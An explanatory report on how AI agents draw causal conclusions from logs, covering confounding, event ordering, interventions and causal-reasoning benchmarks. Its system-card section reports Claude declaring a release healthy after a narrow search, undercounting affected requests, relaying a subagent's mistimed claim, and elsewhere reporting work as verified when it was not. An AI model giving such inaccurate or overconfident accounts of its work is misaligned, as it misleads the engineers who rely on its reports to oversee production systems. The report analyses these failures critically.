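# How AI agents infer causes from logs and justify their causal claims

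## What a log can and cannot show about causes

An AI agent is a language model that works in steps. It calls a tool, such as a database query or a file search, reads the result, and decides what to look at next before it answers. People now use agents to explain why software failed. The agent can rarely experiment on the failed system, so it works from logs. In this report, "logs" includes time-stamped records of events, metrics (measurements such as processor load, taken at intervals), and traces (records of one request's path through many programs), which engineers collectively call telemetry.

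Engineers use root cause analysis to trace a symptom, the visible sign of trouble, back to its root cause, the earliest fault in the system that led to it. *OpenRCA* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built from real software failures, describes a full root cause as a component, a start time and a reason. The symptom often appears far from the root cause, because a fault spreads to whatever depends on the broken component or shares a machine with it.

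In a hypothetical small online shop, browsers send requests to a web server, the web server calls a checkout service, and the checkout service reads and writes a database. At 14:00 the team deploys a new version of the checkout service. At 14:07 customers start seeing error pages. The manager asks an agent for the cause. The agent reads the logs and answers that the deployment caused the errors.

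An agent could write that sentence on the strength of any of five claims, and they need very different evidence.

| Claim | In the shop | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Co-occurrence | Errors are more common in periods with a deployment | Counts from many periods, with and without deployments |
| Order | The deployment came before the errors | Timestamps from clocks that agree closely enough |
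| Possible influence | Something could have passed from the new checkout version to the error page | A chain of messages, or a known dependency |
| Difference-making | Without the deployment there would have been no errors, or fewer | An experiment, or records plus assumptions about what else affects errors |
| Mechanism | The new version never closes its database connections, and by 14:07 the database had none left | Evidence for each link of the chain |

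The table lists the claims roughly from weakest to strongest. The order is only rough because if the connection leak and another fault had each been enough to bring the shop down, the leak could have developed exactly as described, and fixing it alone would still not have prevented the outage.

### The busy shop

Suppose the shop's log covers 200 one-hour periods, and the team deployed something in 100 of them. Failures occurred in 42 of the periods with a deployment and 18 of those without one. Failures were more than twice as common in periods with a deployment, but these counts alone don't show that deploying more than doubles the risk.

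In fact deploying does nothing at all in this shop. Failures occur in 50% of busy periods and 10% of quiet ones, whether or not anyone deployed. The correlation comes from the developers' habits. They ship fixes when customers complain, and customers complain when the shop is busy, so 80 of the 100 deployment periods were busy, against 20 of the 100 others:

- with a deployment: 80 × 0.5 + 20 × 0.1 = 42 failures
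- without one: 20 × 0.5 + 80 × 0.1 = 18 failures

Busyness is a confounder, a common cause of two events that makes them occur together although neither causes the other.

Suppose the manager instead orders a deployment in every period, busy or quiet. Half of all periods are busy, so the failure rate is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 30%. If the manager bans all deployments, the rate is also 30%. Both orders are interventions, which are deliberate changes to one part of a system, with its other inputs left alone, to see what follows. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation that distinguishes observing a deployment from ordering one. P(F | D) is the failure rate in periods when a deployment occurred, and P(F | do(D)) is the failure rate if someone made a deployment occur.

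If the log has a column for busyness, anyone can work out the 30% without giving orders to anybody. The tool is the adjustment formula:

$$P(F \mid do(D=d)) = \sum_{b} P(F \mid D=d, B=b)\, P(B=b)$$

Here B is either busy or quiet. Adjustment keeps the failure rates within busy and quiet periods and changes only their weights. The raw figure of 42% weights the busy and quiet rates 80 to 20, because 80% of deployment periods were busy. The raw figure of 18% weights them 20 to 80, because 20% of the other periods were busy. The formula uses 50 to 50 in both cases, because half of all periods were busy.

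Comparing periods in a log shows the effect of a choice only under a condition that Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, call "no unmeasured confounding" and write as A ⫫ Y(a) | L. A is the choice somebody actually made (deploy or not), Y(a) is the outcome the period would have had under choice a, and L is whatever the log contains about the circumstances. Among periods with the same L, the actual choice must be unrelated to how the period would have gone under either choice. Only one of each period's two possible outcomes happened, so the log alone cannot confirm that the condition holds.

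If nobody logged busyness, the formula can't be used, because both terms on its right-hand side are unknown. The log then gives only the two failure rates, 42% with a new version and 18% without. More data of the same kind would only make these two rates more precise. The same rates could also come from a shop where busyness is irrelevant and new versions really do raise the failure rate from 18% to 42%, so an agent with only this log can't tell which shop it is dealing with.

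Even when a log records how busy the servers were, that column helps only if somebody knows whether busyness influences deployments or deployments influence busyness. Suppose deployments make the servers busy, because each one empties the caches and the machines have to rebuild them. A deployment then raises the chance of a busy period from 20% to 80%, and failures are more common in busy periods. Every count in the log stays the same, but the raw figures now give the true effect, which is that deploying raises the failure rate from 18% to 42%. The adjustment formula wrongly gives an effect of zero.

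### Data without assumptions

This problem is general. In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) sort questions into three layers: seeing (what goes with what), doing (what would happen under an intervention) and imagining (what would have happened had things been different, given what did happen). They prove that answers at one layer almost never determine the answers at the layer above. Observational data, meaning records of a system that nobody deliberately changed in order to learn from the change, therefore generally can't establish what an intervention would do without added assumptions.

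Every system, without exception, has an alternative that would produce the same observational data but respond differently to some intervention. In the usual case, where at least one variable depends on another, the alternative is easy to construct. A single hidden factor drives all the variables at once, in the proportions that reproduce the correlations, and no variable in the log affects any other.

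The correlation can even have the opposite sign to the causal effect. In one of their examples, doctors prescribe a drug mainly to patients with high blood pressure. In this imaginary population, only people with a natural resistance to the disease have high blood pressure. The drug helps resistant people and harms the rest. Of the patients who took it, 74% survived, against 32% of those who did not. But if everyone took it, only 25% would survive, compared with 40% if no one did.

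A lack of correlation doesn't prove that there is no causal effect. Bareinboim and colleagues also construct a case where treatment and recovery look unrelated in the records, yet treating everybody would raise the recovery rate from one half to three quarters, because the people whom the treatment would help never get it. The same could happen in the shop if a team deployed only when the database was idle. Its log would make deployments look harmless, even though deploying at a busy time, such as noon on a Saturday, might cause problems.

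Causal inference from logs is still possible, as the same work states explicitly. The theorem applies only to inference from data alone. Data combined with a partly correct picture of what can influence what are often enough, as in the adjustment formula. Some algorithms recover parts of that picture from the pattern of correlations, but they need further assumptions because the data alone don't supply the causal content.

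The manager asked why the shop failed at 14:07 today, which is a question about a single event and belongs to the layer of imagining. Whether deployments tend to raise the failure rate is a separate question about averages, but the two are easy to confuse because the word "cause" covers both. Wang and colleagues borrow an example to illustrate the difference. Someone offers you $10,000 for calling a coin flip correctly, and you say heads and lose. Saying heads rather than tails makes no difference to your winnings on average, but on this flip it cost you $10,000. Answering questions about single past events generally requires stronger assumptions than answering questions about averages. These assumptions are often untestable, and even a perfect randomised experiment can leave such questions open.

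Engineers can sometimes restore software to an earlier state and rerun it with one thing changed to test whether that thing caused a failure. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey of methods for diagnosing agents' own failures, recommends treating any cause inferred from observation as a hypothesis until such a test supports it. It also recommends repeating the test, since an agent may behave differently on a second run even if nobody changes anything.

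### Order in time

The order of events would help a great deal in the version of the shop where deployments empty the caches. If the load rose before the deployment, the deployment did not cause the rise. The times in a log are most dependable for ruling out causes in this way. One error that *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026), a study of language models diagnosing cloud faults, catalogues is blaming a background save that started at 12:20 for anomalies that began at 12:15.

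With several machines, though, "before" is a less simple notion than it looks. The standard analysis is nearly fifty years old. Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, defined a relation called "happened before" without any reference to clocks. Event a happened before event b if one of three things holds:

- a and b belong to the same process (one running program, roughly), and a comes first in it
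- a is the sending of a message and b is the receipt of that message
- a chain of such steps leads from a to b

If neither event happened before the other, the two are concurrent, whatever a clock on the wall would have shown.

Lamport says the relation means that "it is possible for event a to causally affect event b". In the shop, the start of the new checkout version happened before the first error page, because the checkout service later sent a reply to the web server, which then produced the page. But every earlier request that passed through the checkout service also happened before the error page, and so did the night's routine clean-up job on the database. Happened-before narrows the list of possible causes, sometimes by a lot, but it doesn't show which of the remaining events had any effect.

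Ruling out causes can also go wrong, because two events are concurrent only relative to the messages taken into account. Lamport gives the example of a person who enters a request on one computer and then telephones a friend in another city, who enters a second request there. The first request led to the second, but neither computer has a record of the connection. In the shop, a new checkout version might fill a disk it shares with the web server and bring the server down without any message passing between them.

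Agents can now routinely compute the happened-before relation from a good log, but this does not ensure that they can diagnose a fault. In a recent paper, *How Do LLMs Reason About Distributed Systems Logs?*, Georgiev, Hydher and colleagues gave language models logs of up to 50,000 events with vector clocks, which are lists of counters attached to each event that make happened-before directly checkable. The models had to count concurrent pairs of events and find globally consistent states. The three best (GPT-5.5, o3 and Claude Opus 4.7), which wrote scripts to do the comparisons, missed 8 of 234 answers. The models were then given 16 short logs from a small simulated network, 14 of them with one injected fault, and asked for the type of fault, the nodes involved and the time of onset. The same three models got 5, 8 and 8 of the 16 completely right. The sample is small and newer models may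 do better, but the gap between the two tasks is large. Georgiev and colleagues attribute it to the difficulty of interpreting how the network protocol behaves, which requires knowledge that no event ordering contains.

Most systems do not keep vector clocks. They stamp each event with the local machine's time, and the clocks on different machines disagree. Lamport estimated that a typical crystal clock gains or loses up to about one part in a million, or 86 milliseconds a day if nobody corrects it. Sharma, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Time, Causality, and Observability Failures in Distributed AI Inference Systems*, tested the effect of much smaller errors. They ran a chain of programs on separate machines, one of them a language model producing text, and shifted the language model's timestamps by a set amount. Shifts of up to 3 milliseconds caused no visible problems. At 5 milliseconds,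 some messages appeared in the log to arrive before they were sent. Throughput and output stayed normal, so ordinary alarms would not have gone off.

The threshold of 3 to 5 milliseconds is specific to a set-up with a handful of servers in one rack. It depends on how long a message takes to travel, since a log shows a message being received before it was sent only when the clock error exceeds the travel time. An engineer might worry less about errors that produce an impossible order like this, because they can at least alert somebody.

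Clock errors are harder to notice when two events happen on different machines with no message between them. A small error can swap their order in the log, and the log will still look normal.

Tracing systems record links between events as well as their times. *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) describes Google's system, in which each unit of work carries an identifier for the unit that requested it. The order of a call and its reply then no longer depends on the machines' clocks. Such a link shows only possible influence, though, and its direction can mislead. Requests travel from the web server to the database, but the effects of a failing database travel from the database to the web server.

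Logs can also be missing records. Dapper kept only a fraction of all traces, and its designers found that one request in thousands was enough for many purposes, but it is not enough for rare failures. If one request in a thousand is traced, a fault that hit 20 requests has about a 2% chance of leaving a trace. Dapper also sometimes linked unrelated events, and it did not cover the communication libraries that a few programs used. So an agent that finds no record of contact between two components learns something from this only if it knows that contact would have left a record.

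### What engineers know about their own systems

An epidemiologist has to argue for every assumption about what influences what. Engineers built the system, and they can look much of it up.

A dependency graph records which service calls which and which programs share a machine, so it shows which components could affect others. If the graph is complete and has no route from the checkout service to the login page, an agent can rule out the checkout deployment as a cause of a login failure. However, graphs of declared dependencies often omit shared disks, shared networks and outside suppliers. An agent can also get the graph wrong. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* describes another error, in which a causal explanation relies on a link the graph does not contain, such as a machine slowing down a service that it does not host.

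Source code can show more about causes than a log can. Bareinboim and colleagues represent a system as a set of rules, each of which computes one variable from its direct causes and some outside influences. They point out that anyone who had all the rules could calculate the answer to any causal question. Code contains a large part of these rules. An agent that reads the new checkout version and finds a connection that the program opens and never closes has evidence that no quantity of error counts could provide. But the agent has not yet shown that this leak used up the database's available connections at 14:07, because that depends on traffic and settings, which are not in the code.

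*Tracing and Metrics Design Patterns for Monitoring Cloud-native Applications* (2025) suggests recording the software version and the deployment time in the trace data. This can be very useful for finding causes when a team first sends a small random share of requests to the new version and the rest to the old one, as many teams do. If 6% of requests fail on the new version and 1% on the old in the same hour, busyness cannot explain the gap, because requests were assigned at random. Such a log contains the results of an experiment, which an agent can use if it recognizes them. A log of why each deployment took place is nearly as useful, because it separates releases made at a fixed hour every Tuesday from releases made in response to complaints, where the problem may have started before the release.

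*Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents* (2026), from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that the agent itself should not be a source of assumptions. On this view, agents may inspect data, fetch context and explain methods, but causal links and conclusions must come from data, explicit assumptions, formal algorithms and human experts, because a language model's sense of what causes what may be mere word association or an invented mechanism. The argument is convincing for a link that an agent partly recalls from its training data. It is much weaker for a link that the agent has just read in the shop's configuration file and can point to, because somebody else can open the same file and check.

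### Interventions and mechanisms

The philosopher James Woodward's account of causation fits engineering practice best. Very roughly, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y, so to say that the deployment caused the errors is to say that some intervention on the deployment would have changed the errors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* illustrates the account with a barometer. A falling needle goes with storms because low air pressure causes both, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't change the weather.

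Woodward's conditions on what counts as an intervention are strict, and they make a good test of the commonest experiment in operations, the rollback. At 14:20 the shop's team puts the old checkout version back, and by 14:25 the errors have stopped. That looks decisive. The four conditions show what could still be wrong with it:

- The intervention alone must fix the value of X. A rollback that reaches only half the servers fails this.
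- It must not affect Y by a route that bypasses X. But rolling back restarts the program, and a restart frees stuck connections whichever version comes up afterwards. This is the software equivalent of a placebo effect.
- Nothing that affects Y by another route may have caused the intervention. But teams roll back when errors peak, often at the height of a rush, and rushes end by themselves.
- It must leave the other causes of Y unchanged. If a colleague added two servers at 14:21, it did not.

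Restarting the new version, without changing it, would be a cheap way to test the placebo explanation.

Critics have long complained that the interventionist account of causation is circular, since an intervention is itself a kind of cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that the account cannot reduce causation to anything else, but denies that this makes it empty. Judging whether the rollback was a proper intervention requires knowing about restarts, rushes and extra servers, but not already knowing whether the new version causes errors. This seems right to me as a description of debugging, and an engineer would probably agree. It also matches the theorem about data and assumptions, because causal knowledge about one thing comes partly from causal knowledge about others.

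On this account, omissions can also be causes. If nobody renewed a security certificate and the shop's website went down at midnight, the failure to renew caused the outage, because renewing would have prevented it. An agent that looks only at log entries from around the time of the failure will not find one for the missed renewal.

Woodward's account is about difference-making. Writing about medicine in 2007, the philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued that this is not enough, because establishing a cause normally takes evidence both that cause and effect are suitably correlated and that some mechanism accounts for the correlation. Correlations can also come from chance, bias and confounding, which evidence of a mechanism helps to exclude. Williamson's *Is causal inference just statistical inference?* (2025) defends the idea under the name Evidential Pluralism, and suggests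 that the habit of inferring causation directly from association is partly to blame for the many scientific findings that later fail to hold up.

The main objection to requiring a confirmed mechanism is the case of tobacco. In 1962 Britain's Royal College of Physicians concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, based mostly on comparisons of smokers with non-smokers, well before anyone had confirmed how smoke produces tumours. If that conclusion was justified, which is hard to deny, then a confirmed mechanism cannot be a requirement. Defenders can instead require only that the mechanism be plausible given background knowledge. Illari (2011), in *Mechanistic evidence*, argues that the original thesis conflates several claims and that only its weaker readings are worth supporting. Evidence of a mechanism can also be indirect, and Williamson counts a randomised trial as indirect evidence that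 some mechanism exists, because randomisation makes confounding a less likely explanation of the result.

Investigators have less excuse for leaving a mechanism unconfirmed in software. Confirming one took decades for tobacco, but for the shop it may take ten minutes with the source code and a count of open database connections. The weaker version of the thesis is a poor safeguard when the investigator is a language model, because a model can easily write a plausible mechanism, and can do so just as fluently for the shop where deployments do nothing.

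## A production incident that Claude misread at Anthropic

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 includes an example of an agent that attributed an event to something that happened later. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards, and a system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model. Before the release in June, Anthropic's staff used a nearly final version in their daily work, and the card describes five sessions in which it did worse than a competent engineer would have.

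In one of them, an employee turned on a change to Anthropic's production systems and asked Claude to watch for trouble. The change affected classifiers, which are models that sort requests, for instance into harmful and harmless. A flag, which is a switch that activates new code already installed, controlled the change. All times are in UTC.

| When | What Claude reported | What the records showed |
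|---|---|---|
| About 21:44, six minutes after the first data arrived | The release looked healthy, with no movement in errors | Claude had searched for only one error name |
| An hour later | Nothing called for turning the change off | Errors were building up under other names, 77,000 in all |
| Once people knew there was an incident | The incident had affected 37,000 to 54,000 requests | It had affected about a million |
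| Later in the review | A further type of error was part of the incident | The alert for that error had fired at 21:34, about 3.5 minutes before the change |

The card replaces the names of the errors with placeholders, and it doesn't explain what caused the incident.

### Errors that Claude did not count

The zero that Claude reported at 21:44 was a real count, but Claude had searched for only one error by name. That result couldn't support its claim that there was "no error signal at all." To support that claim, Claude could have counted all failed requests, whatever the error, and compared the total with that of the hour before the release. The change had also been producing data for only about six of the ten minutes searched.

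Claude's count of affected requests was wrong for a different reason. Claude relied on the summary lines that the service normally writes for each request, which include how long the request took. Many affected requests hung until the customer gave up or a one-hour limit cut them off, and those never produced a normal timing entry, so the count left out the requests that had gone worst. Subtracting the requests that finished from the requests that arrived might have helped, but reading the same lines more carefully would not have.

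Both are mistakes about what happened rather than why, but they can still ruin a diagnosis, because an engineer who believes errors did not rise has no reason to ask whether the release raised them.

### The alert that fired too early

Claude wrongly treated the alert from 21:34 as part of an incident that it was tracing to the release. The employee questioned the mechanism rather than the timing, objecting that this was a weird error to get from such an incident. Claude compared the timestamps only after this objection, and conceded that the timing alone ruled out the connection.

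The comparison is a strong refutation in this case because clock errors rarely reach three and a half minutes in a well-run data center. Alerts also tend to fire late, since many wait until a problem has lasted for some time. Whatever set off this alert therefore probably began before 21:34, which widens the gap.

The two times show only that turning on the flag did not cause the alert. A release often has earlier steps, such as installing the new code with the flag still off, and one of those could in principle cause trouble. The card describes this alert as unrelated, so Anthropic presumably found no such link.

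If the alert had fired at 21:41, a few minutes after the change, the same comparison would have proved very little. As with Lamport's happened-before relation, the right order only means that a possible cause hasn't been ruled out.

Some invented numbers show how lopsided the test is. Take all the alerts that fire within an hour of a release, before or after it, and suppose that the release caused 10% of them. Those must all come after it. The unrelated alerts are as likely to come before as after. If an alert came after the release, the probability that the release caused it is:

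$$P(\text{caused} \mid \text{after}) = \frac{0.1 \times 1}{0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.5} \approx 0.18$$

So the right order raises the probability from 10% to 18%, while the wrong order lowers it to zero.

An alert four minutes after a release is more suspicious than one fifty minutes after, but large systems raise a lot of alerts. If unrelated alerts arrive at random, twelve an hour on average, the chance that at least one falls in the ten minutes after a given release is 1 − e⁻², or about 86%. An agent that checks every alert from that evening will usually find one with suitable timing.

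The delay in alerts also now weakens the claim. An alert at 21:41 that averages over the previous ten minutes could reflect trouble that started at 21:33. To support the claim, Claude would have needed more evidence, such as a code path from the classifiers to that error, or a test in which the team turned the flag off and on again while nothing else changed.

### A claim passed from one agent to another

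Claude learned of the alert from an inventory that one of its subagents had compiled. Subagents are separate copies of the model that each do part of a job and report back. The inventory's entry for the alert already read "fired at T−4 min". If T is the moment of the change, which is the usual convention and fits the other times, the alert fired four minutes before the change, so Claude could have rejected the claim without opening any logs.

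Claude instead repeated the other agent's claim. Anyone reading Claude's version might have thought that two agents had each reached the same conclusion, but Claude had copied it from the first. Repeating a claim does not corroborate it, because corroboration requires evidence that does not derive from the evidence already used.

A relayed claim like this mixes what the subagent read (the alert fired at T−4) with what it inferred (the alert belongs to the incident). If subagents had to report the two separately, a few lines of ordinary code could compare the times and reject any claim that puts an effect before its cause. Some agent designs now enforce similar checks on evidence.

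Near the end of the review, Claude acknowledged that the employee's objections had caught a real error three times. It said the trace data had contained the right mechanism, but it had kept leaving the crucial detail out of its prose. This explanation is plausible, but it is also a causal claim made from a log. Anyone with access can check that the alert fired at 21:34, but it is much harder to establish that condensed writing made Claude overlook it, and the published excerpts contain no test of that claim.

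### Forty-one sessions out of 886

The card files the incident under "states an unverified guess as fact", which covers 41 of the 886 sessions in Anthropic's sample (4.6%). This is the largest of the five groups whose sizes the card gives. In the next largest, with 16 sessions, Claude reported work as done or verified when it was not.

The group behind the 4.6% figure includes guesses that have nothing to do with causes and leaves out some unsupported causal claims, so the figure doesn't measure how often Claude gets causes wrong. In another of the card's examples, Claude was helping to look for bugs in a system that stores customers' credentials. It wrote that identically named credentials could collide, so that one customer's requests might run with another customer's credentials. Claude had opened a session to test the idea but had done nothing in it. The card puts this untested causal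 claim in a separate group of three sessions with invented details.

The denominator also includes many everyday sessions that involve no diagnosis, so the rate among sessions with a diagnosis could be much higher. Each session counts once, no matter how many claims it contains. The incident session ran to at least 482 turns and included three separate mistakes.

Anthropic had Claude screen the transcripts with two prompts, one for unambiguous problems that seemed fixable and the other for mistakes that a competent employee wouldn't make. The incident was easy to flag because the employee objected and Claude admitted its errors in writing. If an employee had accepted a wrong cause and moved on, the transcript would have looked like a success. This suggests that the count of 41 is too low, but a screening model can also flag sessions where nothing was wrong, and the card doesn't report how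 often either kind of error occurred.

Anthropic then picked its published examples partly for severity. It uses them to argue that the model cannot yet replace its researchers. Its safety policy sets extra requirements for a model that could, so the company had some reason to dwell on failures. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes this complaint in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* about the corresponding section of a later card, for the models that Anthropic announced on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). He thinks the limitations listed there would not be hard to overcome, and calls the argument "motivated grasping at straws". Even if he is right, his criticism does not cast doubt on the timestamps in the June incident.

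Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, came between those two releases. It says that the model "often states easy-to-check guesses as facts" and fails to verify important claims, although its weaknesses are more modest than those of some earlier models. It quotes no examples from internal use. The habit evidently survived the update, but the card gives no counts, so it doesn't show whether the habit became rarer.

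The September card does report a test of diagnosis, called CoBench. Anthropic gives a model a snapshot of its code, logs, internal messages and documents from a past date, and asks for the root cause of a problem that its engineers later solved. Another model grades the answer against the cause the engineers found. Mythos 5.1 scored somewhat better than Mythos 5 and slightly worse than Claude Opus 5. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 fell short. According to the card, it may have trailed Opus 5 because it tended to run shorter investigations. CoBench measures whether the diagnosis is right, so a guess that happens to be correct can score well, and the scores don't show how often a model states a guess as fact.

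### False premises in failed coding runs

Zhao, Li and colleagues looked at unverified assumptions more broadly in *Failure as a Process* (July 2026). They examined runs of seven models in three agent programs on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Of the 1,794 valid runs, 1,184 failed. For each failure, they identified the decisive error, meaning the one that, looking back over the whole run, determined the outcome. People made the final judgments.

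The most common kind of decisive error, at 30.7%, was a false premise, in which the agent acted on an unverified assumption about the task or its environment. Lack of knowledge came next, at 24.0%. Zhao and colleagues group false premises with four other kinds of error, such as misreading output or forgetting a stated requirement, in which the agent had the information it needed but misused it. These five kinds made up 57.9% of decisive errors.

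In one run, the agent had to set up a shared directory. It tried a command beginning with "sudo", which runs a program with administrator rights, and the system replied that it could not find sudo. The agent concluded that it lacked permission, when in fact the sudo program was missing. It then ran a line that would create the directory and, only if that worked, run a second command with sudo. The system returned another error about sudo. This meant that the second command had started, so the first had succeeded and the directory that the agent thought it could not create already existed. The agent still built everything in the wrong place. As with the minus sign in the subagent's report, the agent had just received the text that contradicted its claim.

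Another run resembles the search for a single error name. The agent tried to move into a project's directory, but the command failed without a message, and the agent assumed it had worked. It then built a whole website in the wrong directory. The first visible error came 21 steps later.

The 30.7% and Anthropic's 4.6% are not comparable, because the first is a share of failures and the second is a share of sessions. False premises caused about one in five of all valid runs to fail, but that figure is still not comparable, because it comes from difficult test tasks with no employee there to object. The models were also older, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, and some runs date from as early as May 2025. The labels are probably decent. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted them, and two people reviewed every failed run. Their agreement was high, though this may be partly because they both started from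 the same draft.

The study also gives reason to suspect that automated screening misses many cases. Zhao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the opening portions of runs and judge whether each could still succeed. When a false premise had already ruled out success, it caught 15% of cases if given only the task's name and 32% if also given the requirements. Anthropic's screening used finished transcripts, which should be easier to judge, but a screener that doesn't know the facts of a case will still have trouble spotting a false assumption about them.

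Wrong diagnoses also wasted many steps. In 24% of the failed runs, the agent noticed a problem after the point of no return and spent most of its remaining steps repairing the wrong one. Those runs accounted for 39% of all wasted steps. Failed and successful runs received visible error signals about equally often (72% and 74%), but agents acted on at least one signal in time in 92% of the successful runs and only 37% of the failed ones. Zhao and colleagues conclude that recovery depends on acting on such signals. That may well be true, but the evidence is an observational correlation, and an easier task could make an agent more likely both to respond sensibly to an error and to succeed.

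## Tests of inferring cause from correlation and event order

The agents in Anthropic's incident and in the failed coding runs often had their facts wrong, so neither case shows how well a model reasons from correct facts. Researchers test this separately by giving a model a short list of true statements and asking which causal claims follow from them.

### Two cases from Corr2Cause

Jin, Liu and colleagues introduced Corr2Cause, the best-known test of this kind, in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (2023). Each question lists all the correlations and independences among two to six variables, then gives a causal claim such as "A directly causes B". The model has to determine whether the claim follows. The variables are named with letters, so a model can't rely on facts it learned in training, such as the link between smoking and cancer.

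Suppose that A and C are independent, but each correlates with B. The reasoning goes like this:

1. Start with a possible link between every pair. A and C are independent, so remove the link between them. A–B and B–C remain.
2. Two links can carry arrows in four ways: A → B → C, A ← B ← C, A ← B → C and A → B ← C.
3. In A → B → C, A influences C by way of B, so A and C would correlate. The same goes for A ← B ← C. In A ← B → C, B is a confounder, so A and C would correlate there too.
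4. Only A → B ← C is left. B is a common effect of A and C, and "A directly causes B" follows.

In the shop, A could be releases on a fixed schedule, C could be rushes of customers and B could be slow pages.

Now suppose that A and C correlate, but the correlation disappears among periods with the same value of B. This again rules out a direct link between A and C, leaving the same four graphs. This time A → B ← C fails because it would make A and C independent overall. The other three fit, but A causes B in only one of them, so "A directly causes B" does not follow.

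The busy shop has this pattern, with deployments as A, busyness as B and failures as C. The graph is A ← B → C if busyness prompts deployments, and A → B → C if deployments make the servers busy. A ← B ← C is also conceivable, since failures make customers reload pages, which keeps the servers busy, and developers may respond to the load by deploying.

Graphs that imply the same independences form a Markov equivalence class. According to the survey *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026), all the graphs in a class have the same links, ignoring direction, and the same common effects of unlinked causes. Independence tests cannot distinguish between these graphs, however many are run. The 5,984 six-variable graphs behind Corr2Cause fall into 2,207 classes, an average of 2.7 graphs each. A claim counts as valid only if it holds in every graph of its class.

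Common effects can also mislead anyone who reads only incident reports. Suppose that releases and rushes each happen in half of all periods, independently, and that pages slow down whenever either happens. Every slow period without a rush then has a release, but only half of the slow periods with a rush do. An archive of only slow periods would therefore show a negative correlation between releases and rushes, even though the two are independent.

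Both derivations depend on assumptions that the correlations themselves can't confirm:

- No hidden variable causes two of the listed ones. Without this assumption, A and B in the common-effect case might correlate only because something unlisted drives both. What survives is weaker, namely that B does not cause A or C.
- No independence arises by accidental cancellation. If a release speeds pages up with a new cache and slows them down by the same amount with a bug, releases and slow pages look independent, and step 1 removes links that should stay. The technical name for this assumption is faithfulness.
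- The graph has no loops. Outages often have them, because slow pages make customers retry, and the retries slow the pages further.

### Scores in 2023

The answer is yes for about 15% of the test questions, so a program that always answers no gets about 85% right. Jin and colleagues therefore compared models by F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines precision (the share of a model's yes answers that are right) with recall (the share of valid claims it accepts). Always answering no scores 0, and random guessing scores about 20.

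None of the 17 models did well. GPT-4 scored 29.1. BART MNLI, a much smaller model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, had the highest score at 33.4. Several models did worse than guessing.

Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on examples of the task, produced high scores, but they fell when Jin and colleagues changed the wording or letters in the questions. The best fine-tuned model, a version of RoBERTa, scored 94.7. Its score fell to 55.5 when they reworded the causal claims without changing their meaning, and to 67.9 when they instead reversed the alphabet, so that A, B and C became Z, Y and X. The largest GPT-3 model's score fell from 85.5 to 65.0 with new wording and to 47.0 with new letters. The logic was the same each time, so the models must have learned a good deal about the phrasing of the training questions.

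### Retests on reasoning models

Newer models do much better. In *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025) tested o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 on Corr2Cause. Both are reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. They prompted the models to follow the Peter–Clark algorithm, the procedure used above for removing links and orienting arrows. Scores rose further when they split the task into four prompts: finding the links, finding the common effects, orienting any other arrows whose direction is forced, and judging the claim.

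Sun, Nogueira and Silva (2025), in *Structured Thinking Matters*, found a similar gain with Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model. It did little better than GPT-4 when they asked it for only a yes or no, but improved when it first had to write the stated relations as a graph.

| Model | Prompt | F1 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | – | 20.4 | Jin and colleagues |
| GPT-4 | One question | 29.1 | Jin and colleagues |
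| Qwen3-32B | Yes or no | 32.7 | Sun and colleagues |
| Qwen3-32B | Graph first | 48.3 | Sun and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Algorithm in one prompt | 64.6 | Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar |
| o3-mini | Algorithm in one prompt | 66.3 | Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Algorithm in four prompts | 79.8 | Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar |
| o3-mini | Algorithm in four prompts | 83.8 | Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar |

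The rise since GPT-4 is partly due to a change in the prompts, which now tell the model which method to use. In the four-prompt version, o3-mini found the links and the common effects almost perfectly (F1 of 1.00 and 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1). It scored 0.95 on the remaining arrows and 0.84 on the final judgment. Most of the drop in score came in this last step, deciding whether a claim holds in every graph that still fits.

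An agent that can run code has little need to make these inferences by reasoning alone. The Peter–Clark algorithm is a short program, and it makes no mistakes when given a complete and exact list of independences. *Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents* presents causal-learn+, a platform where agents prepare the data and explain the results, while standard methods do the causal discovery.

*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) is a harder test of the most recent models. It gave twelve models a table of data, a sandbox for running code and a short story that implies a causal graph. Every model recovered the graph from the story almost without error, but they had more trouble deciding what conclusions the graph allows. GPT-6 Astra passed 90% of the yes-or-no tasks in the harder of two exams, Claude Fable 5.1 passed 85% and the weakest model passed 47%.

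The most common reasoning error was to claim that the data could establish an effect when the graph didn't justify that claim. In one of the stories, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, irrigation increases erosion, and soil permeability, which nobody recorded, affects both irrigation and erosion. Statisticians call the subsidy an instrument because it affects erosion only through irrigation. Getting the average effect from an instrument requires a further assumption that the graph doesn't contain, such as that irrigation affects every field equally. Most of the unsupported claims that Leban and colleagues found involved an instrument. Models that got nearly every answerable question right declined to answer only about half of the unanswerable ones.

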